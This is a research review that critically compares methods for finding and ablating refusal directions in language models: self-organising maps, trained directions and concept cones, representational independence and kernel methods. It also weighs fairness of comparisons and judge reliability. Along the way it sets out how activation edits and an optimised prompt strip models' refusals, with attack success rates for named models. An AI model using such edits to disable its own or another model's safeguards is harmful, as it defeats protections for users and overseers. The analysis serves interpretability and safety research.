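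The edit applies at every layer, so the projections are repeated many times. For two directions with cosine similarity c, each further pass multiplies what remains of the activation in their span by c². This remainder shrinks to a quarter per pass at a similarity of 0.5, but by only about 10% at 0.95, which would leave about 5% after 30 layers if no layer added anything new. Sequential projection therefore approaches joint projection gradually across the layers, and the early layers of the edited model still receive most of the differences between harmful prompts.

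Joint projection would also make the search easier. The order of the directions doesn't affect its result, so there are 11,440 ways to choose seven of 16 directions instead of more than 57 million.

Joint projection depends only on the space that the directions span, and every such space has a perpendicular basis. In the example, removing u and v jointly is the same operation as removing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Overlapping directions may be easier to interpret, but a suitable perpendicular set can remove everything they can. This also weakens Piras and colleagues' objection that methods which force directions to be perpendicular, such as those for finding concept cones (sets of directions whose non-negative combinations all affect refusal), may discard meaningful directions that overlap.

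### Would k-means do the same?

K-means clustering is a more common way to divide data into groups. It assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Piras and colleagues prefer maps because k-means implicitly assumes round clusters, and because a map preserves the layout of the data by placing similar clusters next to each other on the grid.

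The first reason doesn't distinguish the methods as the team used them. Their map also assigns each point to the nearest unit by straight-line distance, so the two methods divide the space in the same way for any given set of centres. As for the second reason, the procedure doesn't use the grid after training. The search treats the 16 directions as separate candidates, and the projections don't depend on which units were neighbours.

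The grid could still matter by influencing where the units end up. How much it does so depends on the width of the neighbourhood function. The appendix gives a width of 0.3 and calls the function Gaussian but doesn't print a formula. The usual one is

h = exp(−d²/(2s²))

where d is the distance from the winner on the grid and s is the width. The documentation of DBGSOM, a software library for such maps, gives this formula. So does the code of MiniSom, another library, which Cytoflow, a package for analysing cell data, includes as a copy. Piras and colleagues probably used MiniSom, since their step-size schedule and the name of their training function match its code.

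For an adjacent unit, d is 1, and a width of 0.3 gives h = exp(−1/0.18), or about 0.004. The neighbour's step size is therefore about 0.4% of the winner's. The effect of other widths on the same unit is very different:

| Width | Neighbour's step size, relative to the winner's |
|---|---|
| 5.7 | 98% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.4% |

MiniSom's default width is 1. According to its documentation, a width equal to the grid's diagonal, about 5.7 for a 4-by-4 map, sometimes helps. If the team also kept MiniSom's default of shrinking the width during training, the neighbour's step size would drop below a billionth of the winner's by the halfway point.

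A unit in the middle of this grid has six neighbours. If they all win as often as it does, their points supply only about 2% of the pull on it, and its own points supply the rest. Without pull from neighbours, the learning rule is a version of k-means that processes one point at a time. The 16 units should therefore lie close to 16 k-means centres. Another run may find different centres, since both methods depend on their starting positions.

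The starting positions may matter more than usual here. According to the DBGSOM documentation, Teuvo Kohonen, who invented the method, recommends a coarse first phase in which the neighbourhood width gradually decreases, so the map learns the overall structure before the details. A wide neighbourhood also pulls units that never win into the data. With a width of 0.3, a unit that starts far from every data point would barely move. The paper's plots show units spread over the dense regions, so this doesn't seem to have been a serious problem, but the grid's arrangement in those plots may come more from the starting positions than from training.

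The study doesn't test k-means, but it compares a four-unit map with the averages of four broad categories that the prompt dataset provides, such as hate speech and unqualified advice. Grouping the prompts by nearest map unit gave a silhouette score of 0.408. Grouping them by category gave −0.168, which means that prompts were on average closer to another category than to their own. This is good evidence that the model doesn't arrange harmful prompts by those four categories, but poor evidence for maps, because the silhouette score is higher for compact groups and any method that assigns points to the nearest centre tends to produce them. The comparison also doesn't test whether removing the category directions would have worked less well.

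Running k-means with 16 centres on the same activations and then repeating the search would show whether the map contributes anything. Training the maps took a few minutes and each search took about eight hours on one graphics processor, so the search would take up nearly all of the test's time.

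## How do directions found by optimisation differ from averages?

Difference in means and self-organising maps compute directions from activations, and researchers test only afterwards whether removing them changes the model's behaviour. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead first defined what adding or removing a refusal direction should do, then used gradient descent to find a vector with those effects.

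### A loss with three parts

Their definition has two requirements. Adding more of the direction should make the model steadily more likely to refuse. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, while its answers to harmless requests stay the same. The team wrote these requirements as a loss, a number that falls as a vector r comes closer to meeting them:

L(r) = λ₁ L_ablation + λ₂ L_addition + λ₃ L_retain

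where the three λs set how much each part counts.

- L_ablation is the cross-entropy loss on prepared answers to harmful requests while r is ablated. It is low when the edited model finds those answers likely.
- L_addition is the same kind of loss on prepared refusals of harmless requests while r is added.
- L_retain is the KL divergence between the original model and the ablated one on harmless requests.

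Training starts with r set to a random vector. At each step, the computer works out how the loss would change if each entry of r changed slightly, moves r a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and rescales r to length 1. The model's weights never change.

The team used the difference-in-means direction to produce the prepared texts. They ablated this direction and recorded the first 30 tokens of the model's answers to harmful requests, then added it and recorded refusals of harmless ones. They also trained each new direction at the same layer as the averaged one and added it at the same strength. This makes the two kinds of direction easy to compare, but the optimiser learned to reproduce behaviour that the averaged direction had already produced.

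Both the ablation part and the addition part of the training objective are necessary. In Llama 3 8B, ablating a direction trained only to induce refusal gave an attack success rate of about 20%, compared with more than 80% for directions trained on a balance of both parts. Removing a direction may therefore do little to stop refusal, even if adding it causes refusal.

The third part of the loss, L_retain, can distinguish between directions that the first part can't. In the earlier example of matched contrast sets, ablating either the pure refusal direction, (1, 0), or the direction mixed with subject matter, along (1, 3), removed refusal, but ablating the mixed direction also disturbed harmless requests on the same subjects. L_retain is therefore lower for (1, 0), but only if the training set includes harmless requests on those subjects, because ablating either direction leaves general harmless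 requests, at (0, 0), unchanged.

### Similar success with less damage

Wollschläger and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction in seven models. The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. In the 2024 study, ablation had lowered every model's score on this benchmark.

| Model | Unedited | Averaged direction ablated | Trained direction ablated |
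|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The trained direction did less damage in every model, though the difference was negligible in Qwen2.5 3B. On average it avoided 40% of the accuracy loss. The prompts used for L_retain were general instructions, not questions from this benchmark, so the benefit extended beyond the training data. But accuracy still fell by 1.8 to 4.4 points, so some of the damage is either hard to separate from refusal or not captured by the retain loss.

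Ablating the trained direction was no better at stopping refusal than ablating the averaged one. Both gave an attack success rate of 72% on the main benchmark, averaged over the seven models. The trained direction had a small advantage (70% against 66%) when a fixed amount of the direction was subtracted instead, an edit that the training never used. Optimisation therefore mainly improved precision, as expected of a method that penalises side effects directly. The averaged method only discards candidates whose side effects are too large, and in Qwen2.5 7B only one candidate passed all its checks.

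Giving more weight to the retain loss reduces side effects further, up to a point. In Qwen2.5 3B, attack success fell only slightly at first as the weight rose, then collapsed. The collapse could mean that refusal and other abilities share part of their representation, or that a heavy penalty stops the optimiser from learning anything useful.

### Concept cones

Since random starting vectors can lead to different solutions, Wollschläger and colleagues next looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A concept cone has N perpendicular basis directions b₁ to b_N and contains every combination

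r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two basis directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The team excluded negative coefficients because adding −b₁ should make refusal less likely, not more.

Ablating r has the same effect as ablating −r, but b₁ + b₂ and b₁ − b₂ lie along different lines, and only the first is in the cone. A five-dimensional cone covers one sixteenth of the lines in the five-dimensional space around it. Finding such a cone is therefore a much weaker result than finding a five-dimensional space in which every direction controls refusal.

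To train a cone, the team repeatedly drew random unit vectors uniformly from it and averaged their losses. They added the average loss of the basis directions, because these lie at the edges of the cone and tend to fail first. After each step they made the basis directions perpendicular again, as for joint projection.

They then drew 256 directions from each finished cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But the weakest directions became much weaker as the dimension rose, so a growing share of the cone had little effect on refusal. The study sets no minimum effect for every direction, so the dimension of a model's refusal cone is partly a matter of judgement. Most directions, even in the larger cones, still induced refusal when added.

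In the Qwen2.5 family, the decline was faster in smaller models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that longer activations leave more room for separate refusal directions. An activation has 5,120 entries in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. But five perpendicular directions fit easily in 1,536 dimensions, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. The smallest model's cones also started lower, with 54% attack success for a single trained direction, against 76% for the largest model.

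*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to true and false statements and found a similar but less regular pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating one direction at a time from a two-dimensional cone turned all the correct answers into wrong ones, while directions from a five-dimensional cone did so for only 27.1%. In Qwen2.5 3B, however, a four-dimensional cone worked better than a two-dimensional one, so the result must depend partly on how well the optimisation went.

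### One trigger can produce a whole cone

The cone results are often read as evidence that refusal has several mechanisms, but a model with only one can produce them too. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first entry of a three-dimensional activation exceeds 0.5 and ignores the other two entries. A harmful request has the activation (1, 3, 0), and a harmless one has (0, 0, 0). Take two perpendicular directions of length 1:

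r₁ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and r₂ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.71)

| Direction ablated | Harmful activation afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3, 0) | Refused |
| r₁ | (0, 2, −1.41) | Answered |
| r₂ | (0, 2, 1.41) | Answered |
| Halfway between r₁ and r₂ | (−1, 1, 0) | Answered |
| r₁ and r₂ jointly | (−1, 1, 0) | Answered |

Ablating any direction in the cone between r₁ and r₂ brings the first entry to zero or below. Adding twice any such direction to the harmless request raises that entry to at least 1, so the model refuses. Ablation leaves the harmless request unchanged. The cone meets every requirement in the definition, although the model has no second mechanism.

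The example works because r₁ and r₂ differ only in an entry that the model does not use. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes the general argument for activation addition that adding a vector with no effect on the output to a working direction gives another working direction. The proof treats the later layers as approximately linear, so it is most reliable for small edits.

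Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether directions in a cone complement each other. They drew several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and, for each harmful request, counted only the most successful direction. As a control, they sampled the same number of responses under a single trained direction and again counted only the best. The cone did better with few tries, but with more tries the randomness of the responses mattered more. In a separate comparison of cones, the benefit grew with dimension up to four and then levelled off.

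This is good evidence that different directions work on different requests, but again, that can happen without separate mechanisms. In the example, the model answers a request at (1, 3, 2) after ablation of r₁ but refuses it after ablation of r₂. For a request at (1, 3, −2), the results are reversed. Choosing the better direction for each request therefore helps, even though the model has a single trigger.

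### Why orthogonal directions interact

Ablating a direction doesn't immediately change an activation's component along a perpendicular direction, but it can change that component after the next layer, because the layer's output may depend on the part that was removed. For example, suppose a layer takes the component along u = (1, 0) and adds the same amount along the perpendicular direction v = (0, 1). It turns the activation (2, 1) into (2, 3). If a researcher ablates u first, the layer receives (0, 1) and adds nothing, so the component along v ends at 1 instead of 3.

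To look for this effect in real models, Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction constrained to be perpendicular to the averaged one. On 128 harmful requests, they measured each direction's cosine similarity with the last token's activation across the layers. Ablating either direction reduced the other's expression in later layers. The new direction could therefore stop refusal by weakening the averaged one's expression in those layers, rather than through a separate mechanism.

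### Representational independence

The team proposed a stricter condition to exclude this. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer,

cos(x, v) = cos(x_r, v) and cos(x, r) = cos(x_v, r)

where x is the activation in a normal run, x_r is the activation at the same layer when r is ablated throughout the run, and x_v is the same for v. The condition covers indirect effects because the team compares the directions again after each layer has processed the edited activations.

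They added a fourth term to the loss, which penalises the squared difference between the two sides of each equation. They applied this term only to the first 90% of layers, because applying it close to the output restricted the model's predictions too much. They first searched for a direction independent of the averaged one, then for another independent of both, and so on. Results varied so much between runs that they trained five candidates each time and kept the one that did best on validation prompts.

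Real directions can satisfy the equations only approximately. Cosine similarity depends on the length of the whole activation, and deleting one component shortens the activation, which slightly raises its cosine similarity with every perpendicular direction. If the deleted direction had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with the activation, the other similarities rise by about 6%. The penalty therefore makes the differences small rather than zero, so independence is a matter of degree.

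The search found several directions whose removal raised attack success well above the level for random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the first of them hardly affected the expression of the averaged direction, and ablating the averaged direction hardly affected the expression of the first. This is the study's strongest evidence against a literal reading of the claim that a single direction controls refusal. The model sometimes stops refusing while the averaged direction is still strongly present, so that direction is not always enough to cause refusal.

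The independent directions are also weaker than the averaged one. An automatic search found text that suppressed the first independent direction and encouraged the model to comply. This text led to harmful answers in 36% of cases, which the team describes as similar to the effect of ablating the direction itself. Ablating the averaged direction led to harmful answers in 53% to 80% of cases across the seven models. Each further independent direction tended to work less well than the one before, either because the models have few such directions or because every additional condition makes the search harder.

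The text search also showed that changing a prompt can reduce the component along the first independent direction without any edit to the activations. But the search explicitly rewarded that reduction, so the result doesn't show that ordinary prompts control refusal through this direction.

### What the independence test leaves open

A direction can pass the independence test without carrying any information about harm. The test requires that ablating the averaged direction hardly affects the new one, so the two are nearly perpendicular. Harmful and harmless requests therefore have almost the same average component along the new direction at the layer where the averaged direction comes from.

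Suppose the first of two activation entries is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, while the second is always 1. The model refuses when their sum exceeds 1.5. The sum is 2 for harmful requests, which the model refuses, and 1 for harmless ones, which it answers. The difference in means is (1, 0). Ablating the second entry lowers the sum for harmful requests to 1, so the model answers them, and adding 1 to that entry makes the model refuse harmless requests. Neither edit changes the first entry. If these are two entries among thousands, the cosine similarities barely change either, so the two directions pass the test.

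Yet the second entry is a constant that contains no information about the request. The trigger depends on it, so removing it has the same effect as raising the threshold. Affine ablation could reveal such cases, because it resets a component to its average on harmless requests instead of to zero. In the example that average is 1, so nothing would change and the refusals would continue. If a trained direction stopped refusal under plain ablation but not under affine ablation, its effect would probably come from removing a constant. A direction in a real model might still carry information about harm at other layers, so the experiment would be worth doing.

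The test therefore shows that one direction doesn't act by changing how strongly the other is present. The two may still be part of the same mechanism if a later layer combines them into one decision, as the sum does here.

### Removing independent directions together

Wollschläger and colleagues removed several of the independent directions at once from Gemma 2 2B to see whether the directions capture different aspects of refusal. Attack success rose with each additional direction and passed the rate for the single averaged direction once they removed four or more, with smaller gains after that. Piras and colleagues describe this work as ablating directions one by one, which is true of the cone experiments but not of this one.

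In the earlier example with one trigger, removing r₁ and r₂ together had no more effect than removing either alone. The rise in Gemma 2 2B is therefore more informative than the existence of a cone. It shows that removing any one direction leaves some refusals in place, and that removing the others as well stops some of those. But several partial edits to one mechanism could also produce this rise, particularly if the model stops refusing only when some total falls below a threshold.

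As a control, the team removed averaged directions taken from several layers and found no improvement over removing one, so removing more directions is not enough on its own. The control is a weaker test of whether independence matters, because averages from neighbouring layers may be nearly parallel, and removing several nearly parallel directions deletes little more than removing one. A better control would be to train an equal number of perpendicular directions without the independence penalty. If removing these together worked as well, the gain would come from training several directions rather than from their independence.

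The joint result comes from one small model, and the study reports no benchmark scores for it. The retain loss limited the side effects of each direction separately, but removing four together could have larger side effects than removing any one of them would suggest.

### Many routes to the same target

Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions on the same target texts, which they had generated with the averaged direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have limited how distinct the resulting mechanisms could be. They also can't rule out that their search missed other regions of activation space that control refusal.

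The more serious objection is that the optimiser may have found many ways to disturb one mechanism. The loss rewards a vector for producing the target text, whatever happens inside the model. The independence penalty then rules out routes that go through directions already found, which pushes the optimiser towards new ones, including routes the model doesn't normally use.

Researchers have documented such routes in a related kind of experiment, which copies only the component along one direction from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can mislead. Suppose the first entry of an activation varies between prompts but doesn't affect the output, while the second is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. If one run has the activation (2, 0) and another has (0, 0), copying the component along (0.71, 0.71) from the first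 run to the second produces (1, 1). The output changes because the second entry is now 1, which never happens in normal use. Ablation can also change the second entry, since removing this direction from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1).

The size of an edit doesn't reveal this problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the copied component is never longer than the natural difference between the two runs, and likewise ablation never removes more than the activation's own length. The paper cites a case where editing one direction inside a layer changed the measured output by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's entire output had a far smaller effect. However, it notes that the 2023 team considers the residual stream, where researchers look for refusal directions, less prone to the problem. Nobody has shown that the trained refusal directions work this way, but the experiments on cones and independence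 can't rule it out.

Methods that don't use gradient training also find different directions with similar effects. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, extracted directions with k-means, PCA and singular value decomposition. All three methods gave good control over refusals of harmful requests in one of their two models, and two of the methods did in the other. But a single direction controlled these refusals nearly as well as several did. Finding several directions that work therefore doesn't show that more than one is needed.

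Wollschläger and colleagues suggest training on more varied target answers, or replacing the fixed targets with a reward from a judge model. Either change would test whether the directions depend on the answers that the averaged direction produced. It would still be unclear whether the directions act on separate mechanisms, because an optimiser rewarded for any compliant answer could find several directions that act on the same one.

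## Do several directions beat one when the comparison is fair?

Models usually answer a larger share of harmful requests when researchers remove several refusal directions than when they remove one. But the studies that report this often change more than the number of directions. A team may also have searched harder for the several directions than for the single one, or damaged the model more by removing them, and either could explain the increase.

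A fair comparison keeps these things the same for one direction and for several:

- the prompts that supply the directions, and the prompts that test their removal
- the search effort, meaning how many candidates the researcher tries before keeping the best
- the judge and the system prompt
- the damage to the model's other abilities

The researcher should also settle the number of directions before looking at the test results.

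### The map results against stronger baselines

Piras and colleagues searched much harder for several directions than for one. They chose each set of map directions from up to 512 trials, but for their baseline, the plain difference in means, they chose only the layer. Testing on new prompts corrects for scores that were high by luck, but the sets still benefit from having been picked from more candidates. Searching for the best single direction among the map's 16 candidates would have taken only 16 trials.

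The team also took the averaged direction only from the last token, whereas Arditi and colleagues had considered several token positions. The choice of layer, however, favored the single direction, because the team picked the layer where removing that direction suppressed refusal most and then took the map directions from the same layer.

Each model's headline rate is the highest of its six test results, so the team appears to have chosen the number of directions using the test prompts. This makes little difference on average, since the headline rates average 79.8% and using seven directions in every model would have given 78.6%. The defended Mistral model is the only one where the choice matters much.

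Sampling error is a larger problem. With 159 test prompts, a rate near 90% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The study also tested a second baseline, a single direction found by gradient training. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and the last column shows the rate for several directions minus the better of the two single-direction rates.

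| Model | Averaged direction | Trained direction | Best of two to seven | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 59.1 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1 | 32.1 | 88.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1 | 83.0 | 88.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8 | 45.9 | 91.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.1 | 89.3 | 93.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0 | 76.1 | 96.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9 | 91.8 | 96.3 | 4.5 |
| Mistral 7B, defended | 5.0 | 1.3 | 25.8 | 20.8 |

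In Gemma 2 9B, one trained direction does almost as well as several map directions. The averaged direction was a poor one in that model, so the 57-point gain over it is weak evidence of how many directions refusal needs. The gaps between the trained direction and the map directions in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 7B and Qwen2.5 3B are all smaller than two standard errors, so chance could explain them.

Results from other studies cast doubt on two of the larger gaps. On the same benchmark, Arditi and colleagues reached 84.3% in Qwen 14B by removing one averaged direction, which would shrink the gap from 17 points to 7.5. In Llama 3 8B, their judge classed only 15% of answers as safe after the same edit, and Wollschläger and colleagues reported single directions with more than 80% attack success. Different test prompts and judges could explain part of the difference, but the map study's single-direction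 rates of 15% and 32% look low by comparison.

Before any edit, Qwen 7B answered 43% of the benchmark's requests in the map study and 7% in the 2024 study. The two set-ups must therefore differ in something other than ablation, perhaps the system prompt, the prompt format or how the models generated text.

In Llama 2 7B, removing one direction reached 0% in the map study and 22.6% in the original paper. Removing seven directions in the map study still beat the higher of these results by 36.5 points. But without the system prompt, removing one direction reached 79.9% in the original paper, which is higher than the map study's result for seven directions with the default prompt.

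Three gaps remain despite these doubts: about 37 points in Llama 2 7B with its default system prompt, 18 in Qwen2.5 7B, and 21 in the defended Mistral model (13 with seven directions). They are good evidence that the selected sets worked better than the available single directions, but they don't show that the number of directions was the reason. No single direction went through the same search, and the team did not measure damage to other abilities.

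### How the kernel method finds directions

In July 2026, Winninger compared one, three and five directions found by the same method, which holds much more constant than comparing directions from different methods. The method trains a flexible classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest.

The classifier is a kernel machine. It predicts the label of a new activation from the labels of the training activations and gives nearby ones more influence. The influence between two activations u and v is

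K(u, v) = exp(−√((u − v)ᵀM(u − v)) / L)

where L sets how slowly influence fades with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts toward distance. If M gives a direction no weight, two activations that differ only along that direction count as identical. The method improves M in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe. Build the first M from the probe's direction and the ten directions along which the activations vary most.
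2. Fit the classifier f with the current M. Its output f(x) is a weighted sum of K(xᵢ, x) over the training activations xᵢ, with weights that reproduce the labels closely without growing too large.
3. At each training activation, compute the gradient g of f. This vector points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, and its length is the rate of the rise.
4. Form the matrix g gᵀ for each activation and average these matrices. The result is called the average gradient outer product.
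5. Move M part of the way toward this average and return to step 2.
6. After a few rounds, take the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of M. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue μᵢ of each one measures how strongly the classifier's output varies along it.

For example, suppose the classifier's output rises by 3 per unit along the first axis for violent requests, and by 1 per unit along the second axis for fraudulent ones. The gradients are then (3, 0) and (0, 1). With equal numbers of both kinds of request, averaging the gradients gives a single vector, (1.5, 0.5). Averaging their outer products gives a diagonal matrix with eigenvalues 4.5 and 0.5, which keeps both axes as separate directions.

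Winninger then removes the first k directions with decreasing strength:

x' = x − Σᵢ (μᵢ/μ₁) vᵢ(vᵢ·x)

The edit deletes the whole component along v₁ but, to limit damage, only a fraction μᵢ/μ₁ of the component along each later direction. In the example, this fraction is one ninth for the second axis. "Five directions" in this study therefore means one full ablation and four partial ones, which is a weaker edit than joint projection.

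The first step also limits which directions the method can find. Winninger points out that starting from the probe's direction alone would never produce a second direction, because the classifier's output doesn't depend on any direction to which M gives no weight, so its gradient has no component along that direction. By the same reasoning, every direction the method returns from the full starting matrix must lie in the space of at most 11 dimensions spanned by the probe's direction and the ten directions of greatest variation. As with the self-organising map, the extra directions therefore come from the parts of activation space where prompts differ most, whether or not those differences concern refusal.

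### Four methods on the same models

Winninger tested Qwen2.5 7B and four Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The comparison included three other methods: a single averaged direction, a concept cone trained by gradient descent, and a method that groups harmful prompts by topic and computes a difference in means for each group. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. Cells with three numbers show the rates for one, three and five directions.

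| Model | Unedited | Averaged | Trained cone | Topic clusters | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 67 / 72 / 72 | 62 / 74 / 74 | 77 / 75 / 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 76 / 78 / 79 | 75 / 79 / 79 | 73 / 72 / 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 / 56 / 56 | 45 / 63 / 91 | 52 / 83 / 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 23 / 28 / 34 | 2 / 22 / 37 | 20 / 62 / 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | not run | 0 / 9 / 12 | 6 / 17 / 19 |

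The comparison within the kernel column is the fairest, because the prompts, judges and extraction method stay the same while the number of directions changes. The result is clearest in Qwen3 8B, where attack success rose to 20% with one kernel direction, 62% with three and 73% with five. The best single direction from any method reached 23%, so a better single direction would have to add 50 points to match five. In Qwen3 4B, attack success rose from about 50% or less with one direction to over 90% with five under both the kernel and cluster methods, so the gain there doesn't depend on one way of extracting directions.

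In Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 1.7B, removing one direction eliminated most of the refusal, and removing three kernel directions did slightly worse. Removing a fourth and fifth as well added about 20 points. One of those two might carry a separate trigger for refusal, but greater disruption of the model could produce the same gain on this measure.

In Qwen3 14B, no method exceeded 19%, so most refusals remained. Winninger suggests that larger models spread complex behaviours over more dimensions. That could explain the result, but so could a failure to find the relevant directions, or a chain of thought that led the model back to a refusal. The edited 14B model also lost accuracy on a general-knowledge test, while the 8B model kept its score. Winninger could not explain the loss.

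Comparisons between columns are less fair. Winninger trained the cones on different prompts from the kernel method and with the models' reasoning switched off, although the models could reason during the test. This mismatch may partly account for the small gains from larger cones, which were between 3 and 11 points. The kernel method's training prompts came partly from the benchmark that also supplied the test, which gave it an advantage over the cones. Any overlap probably had a small effect, because a handful of directions can't store hundreds of requests.

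If the averaged direction came from topic-matched prompts, its 7% in Qwen3 8B could also partly reflect the weakness that Petrov found in such directions.

Two further tests suggest that the extra directions do not work like the first. When Winninger removed only the later kernel directions, the edit was much less effective. In Qwen3 8B, adding the first direction to harmless requests made the model refuse them. Adding the second caused some refusals but soon turned the output into nonsense, the third and fourth had no meaningful effect, and the fifth never caused a refusal. Only the first direction clearly both stops refusal when removed and causes it when added. The others may carry a part of refusal that works only together with the first, or other information that the model needs to refuse.

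### Are random directions a strong enough control?

Winninger also removed one, three and five random directions. In the smallest model, attack success rose from 22% to 45%, so a substantial part of the effect of any edit to that model may be unrelated to refusal. In the other models, removing random directions did not reduce refusal. The refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B did not change even with ten random directions removed.

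This shows that not just any five directions will do. The effect could still come from general disruption, though, because ablating a random direction changes an activation very little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, ten random directions together account for an average of 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of an activation's squared length. Epifantsev and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.34 between the activations for harmful prompts and the refusal direction. A direction with that similarity accounts for 0.34², or about 12%, of the squared length, so removing it deletes almost 50 times as much as removing ten random ones.

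Edits other than ablation can be matched more closely in size. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares edits along a direction linked to abstention (declining to answer) with edits of similar size along random directions. The random edits produced no clear systematic change in abstention, but this control was run only once. For ablation, drawing the random directions from the space in which activations vary most could bring the sizes closer. In Winninger's study, the natural choice would be the 11-dimensional space from which all the kernel directions come. If removing five random directions from that space raised attack success as much as removing the five kernel directions, the kernel method would have found nothing specific to refusal.

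### Equal search budgets

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared ways of removing refusal from ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, mainly to see whether newer releases resist removal more. The design also helps measure the value of extra directions, because every method had the same nominal budget of 100 search trials. From each search, Young kept the trial with the fewest refusals on development prompts among those where the KL divergence of the first answer token on harmless prompts was at most 0.1. A judge model then counted the remaining refusals on 972 new harmful prompts.

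Three of the edits bear on the number of directions. One removed a plain difference in means. Another also removed one direction, but first made it perpendicular to the average harmless activation and afterwards restored the size of the edited weights. The third removed four directions from self-organising maps. Averaged over the ten models, the judge counted refusals on these shares of the harmful prompts:

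| Edit | Directions | Refusal left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 |
| Plain difference in means | 1 | 52 |
| Map | 4 | 33 |
| Adjusted difference in means | 1 | 21 |

The map edit left less refusal than the plain single-direction edit in all ten models, but more than the adjusted single-direction edit in seven of them. With only the plain edit as a baseline, the extra directions would have seemed to give an advantage that a better edit of one direction can match or exceed. The map edit also restored the size of the weights, which the plain edit did not, so its lead over the plain edit can't be attributed to the number of directions alone.

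The adjusted edit's advantage over the map varied across models. In four models the two were within 4 points of each other, in five the adjusted edit left at least 20 points less refusal, and in one it left 23 points more. These results show that how an edit removes a direction can matter more than how many directions it removes, but they don't establish that one direction is generally better than four.

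Young trained a map at each layer, took the four units that won most often, made their directions perpendicular and removed the later ones with decreasing strength. The original method instead searches for the best set of directions from one layer, so the study is not a replication of the map results. Young warns that the study's narrower search may understate what the original method can do.

The cap on KL divergence also did not make the damage equal. In 9 of the 24 searches for direction-based edits in the larger models, the cap excluded no trial with fewer refusals than the selected one, so those edits were not all pushed to the same limit. Across the edited models, changes in accuracy on other tasks correlated with a divergence computed over whole answers but not with the capped divergence, so the whole-answer divergence would be a better quantity to hold equal.

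### Variation between runs and between judges

A search that includes random choices can give a different result each time. Young repeated ten searches on the two smallest models with a new random seed, and the remaining refusal changed significantly in all ten. The typical change was 9.4 points and the largest was 25.2. From these, Young estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a single search, which implies a standard deviation of 13 points for the difference between two searches. A difference between two searches on one model would therefore have to exceed about 26 points to stand out from this variation.

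By that standard, the map's lead over the plain single direction is clear in only four of the ten models. The average lead of 20 points is more reliable, because averaging ten differences reduces the standard error to about 4 points if the runs vary independently. They may not be fully independent, since the main searches all used the same seed. The estimate also assumes that larger models vary as much as the two small ones.

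Variation this large would obscure the 4-to-5-point gaps in Piras and colleagues' study. But their searches had fewer settings to vary and appear steadier. In Llama 3 8B, five separate searches for three to seven directions all ended between 86% and 88%.

The method of counting refusals adds further uncertainty. Young's searches minimised the number of answers with stock refusal phrases in their first 100 tokens, while the final scores came from a judge model. Across 42 edited models, the two measures gave almost the same average refusal rate, but for a typical model they differed by 7 percentage points, in either direction. On full answers of up to 512 tokens, keyword matching gave a refusal rate 8.4 percentage points higher than the judge's, partly because edited models often put warnings and disclaimers late in answers that otherwise comply.

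Editing the models made keyword matching on full answers agree less with the judge. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones. Two judge models agreed much better with each other on the edited models, with a kappa of 0.82. Without human labels, this agreement can't show that the judges were right, because both may make the same mistakes.

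Winninger used a strict and a lenient judge, which agreed on 84% of the answers, and neither was clearly better. Even people find some answers hard to classify, such as one that agrees to a harmful request and then gives useless information. That answer counts as a success if success means not refusing, but not if it means giving harmful help. This also affects comparisons between studies, because a refusal rate of 20% doesn't imply an attack success rate of 80%. In Young's larger edited models, a second judge found harmful content in only 75% of the answers that the first had not counted as refusals.

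Disagreement on 16% of answers makes the small differences Winninger reports between methods unreliable, but it casts much less doubt on the rise from 20% to 73% in Qwen3 8B. That rise and the similar one in the 4B model remain the best evidence that several directions can do more than one.

### Controls still missing

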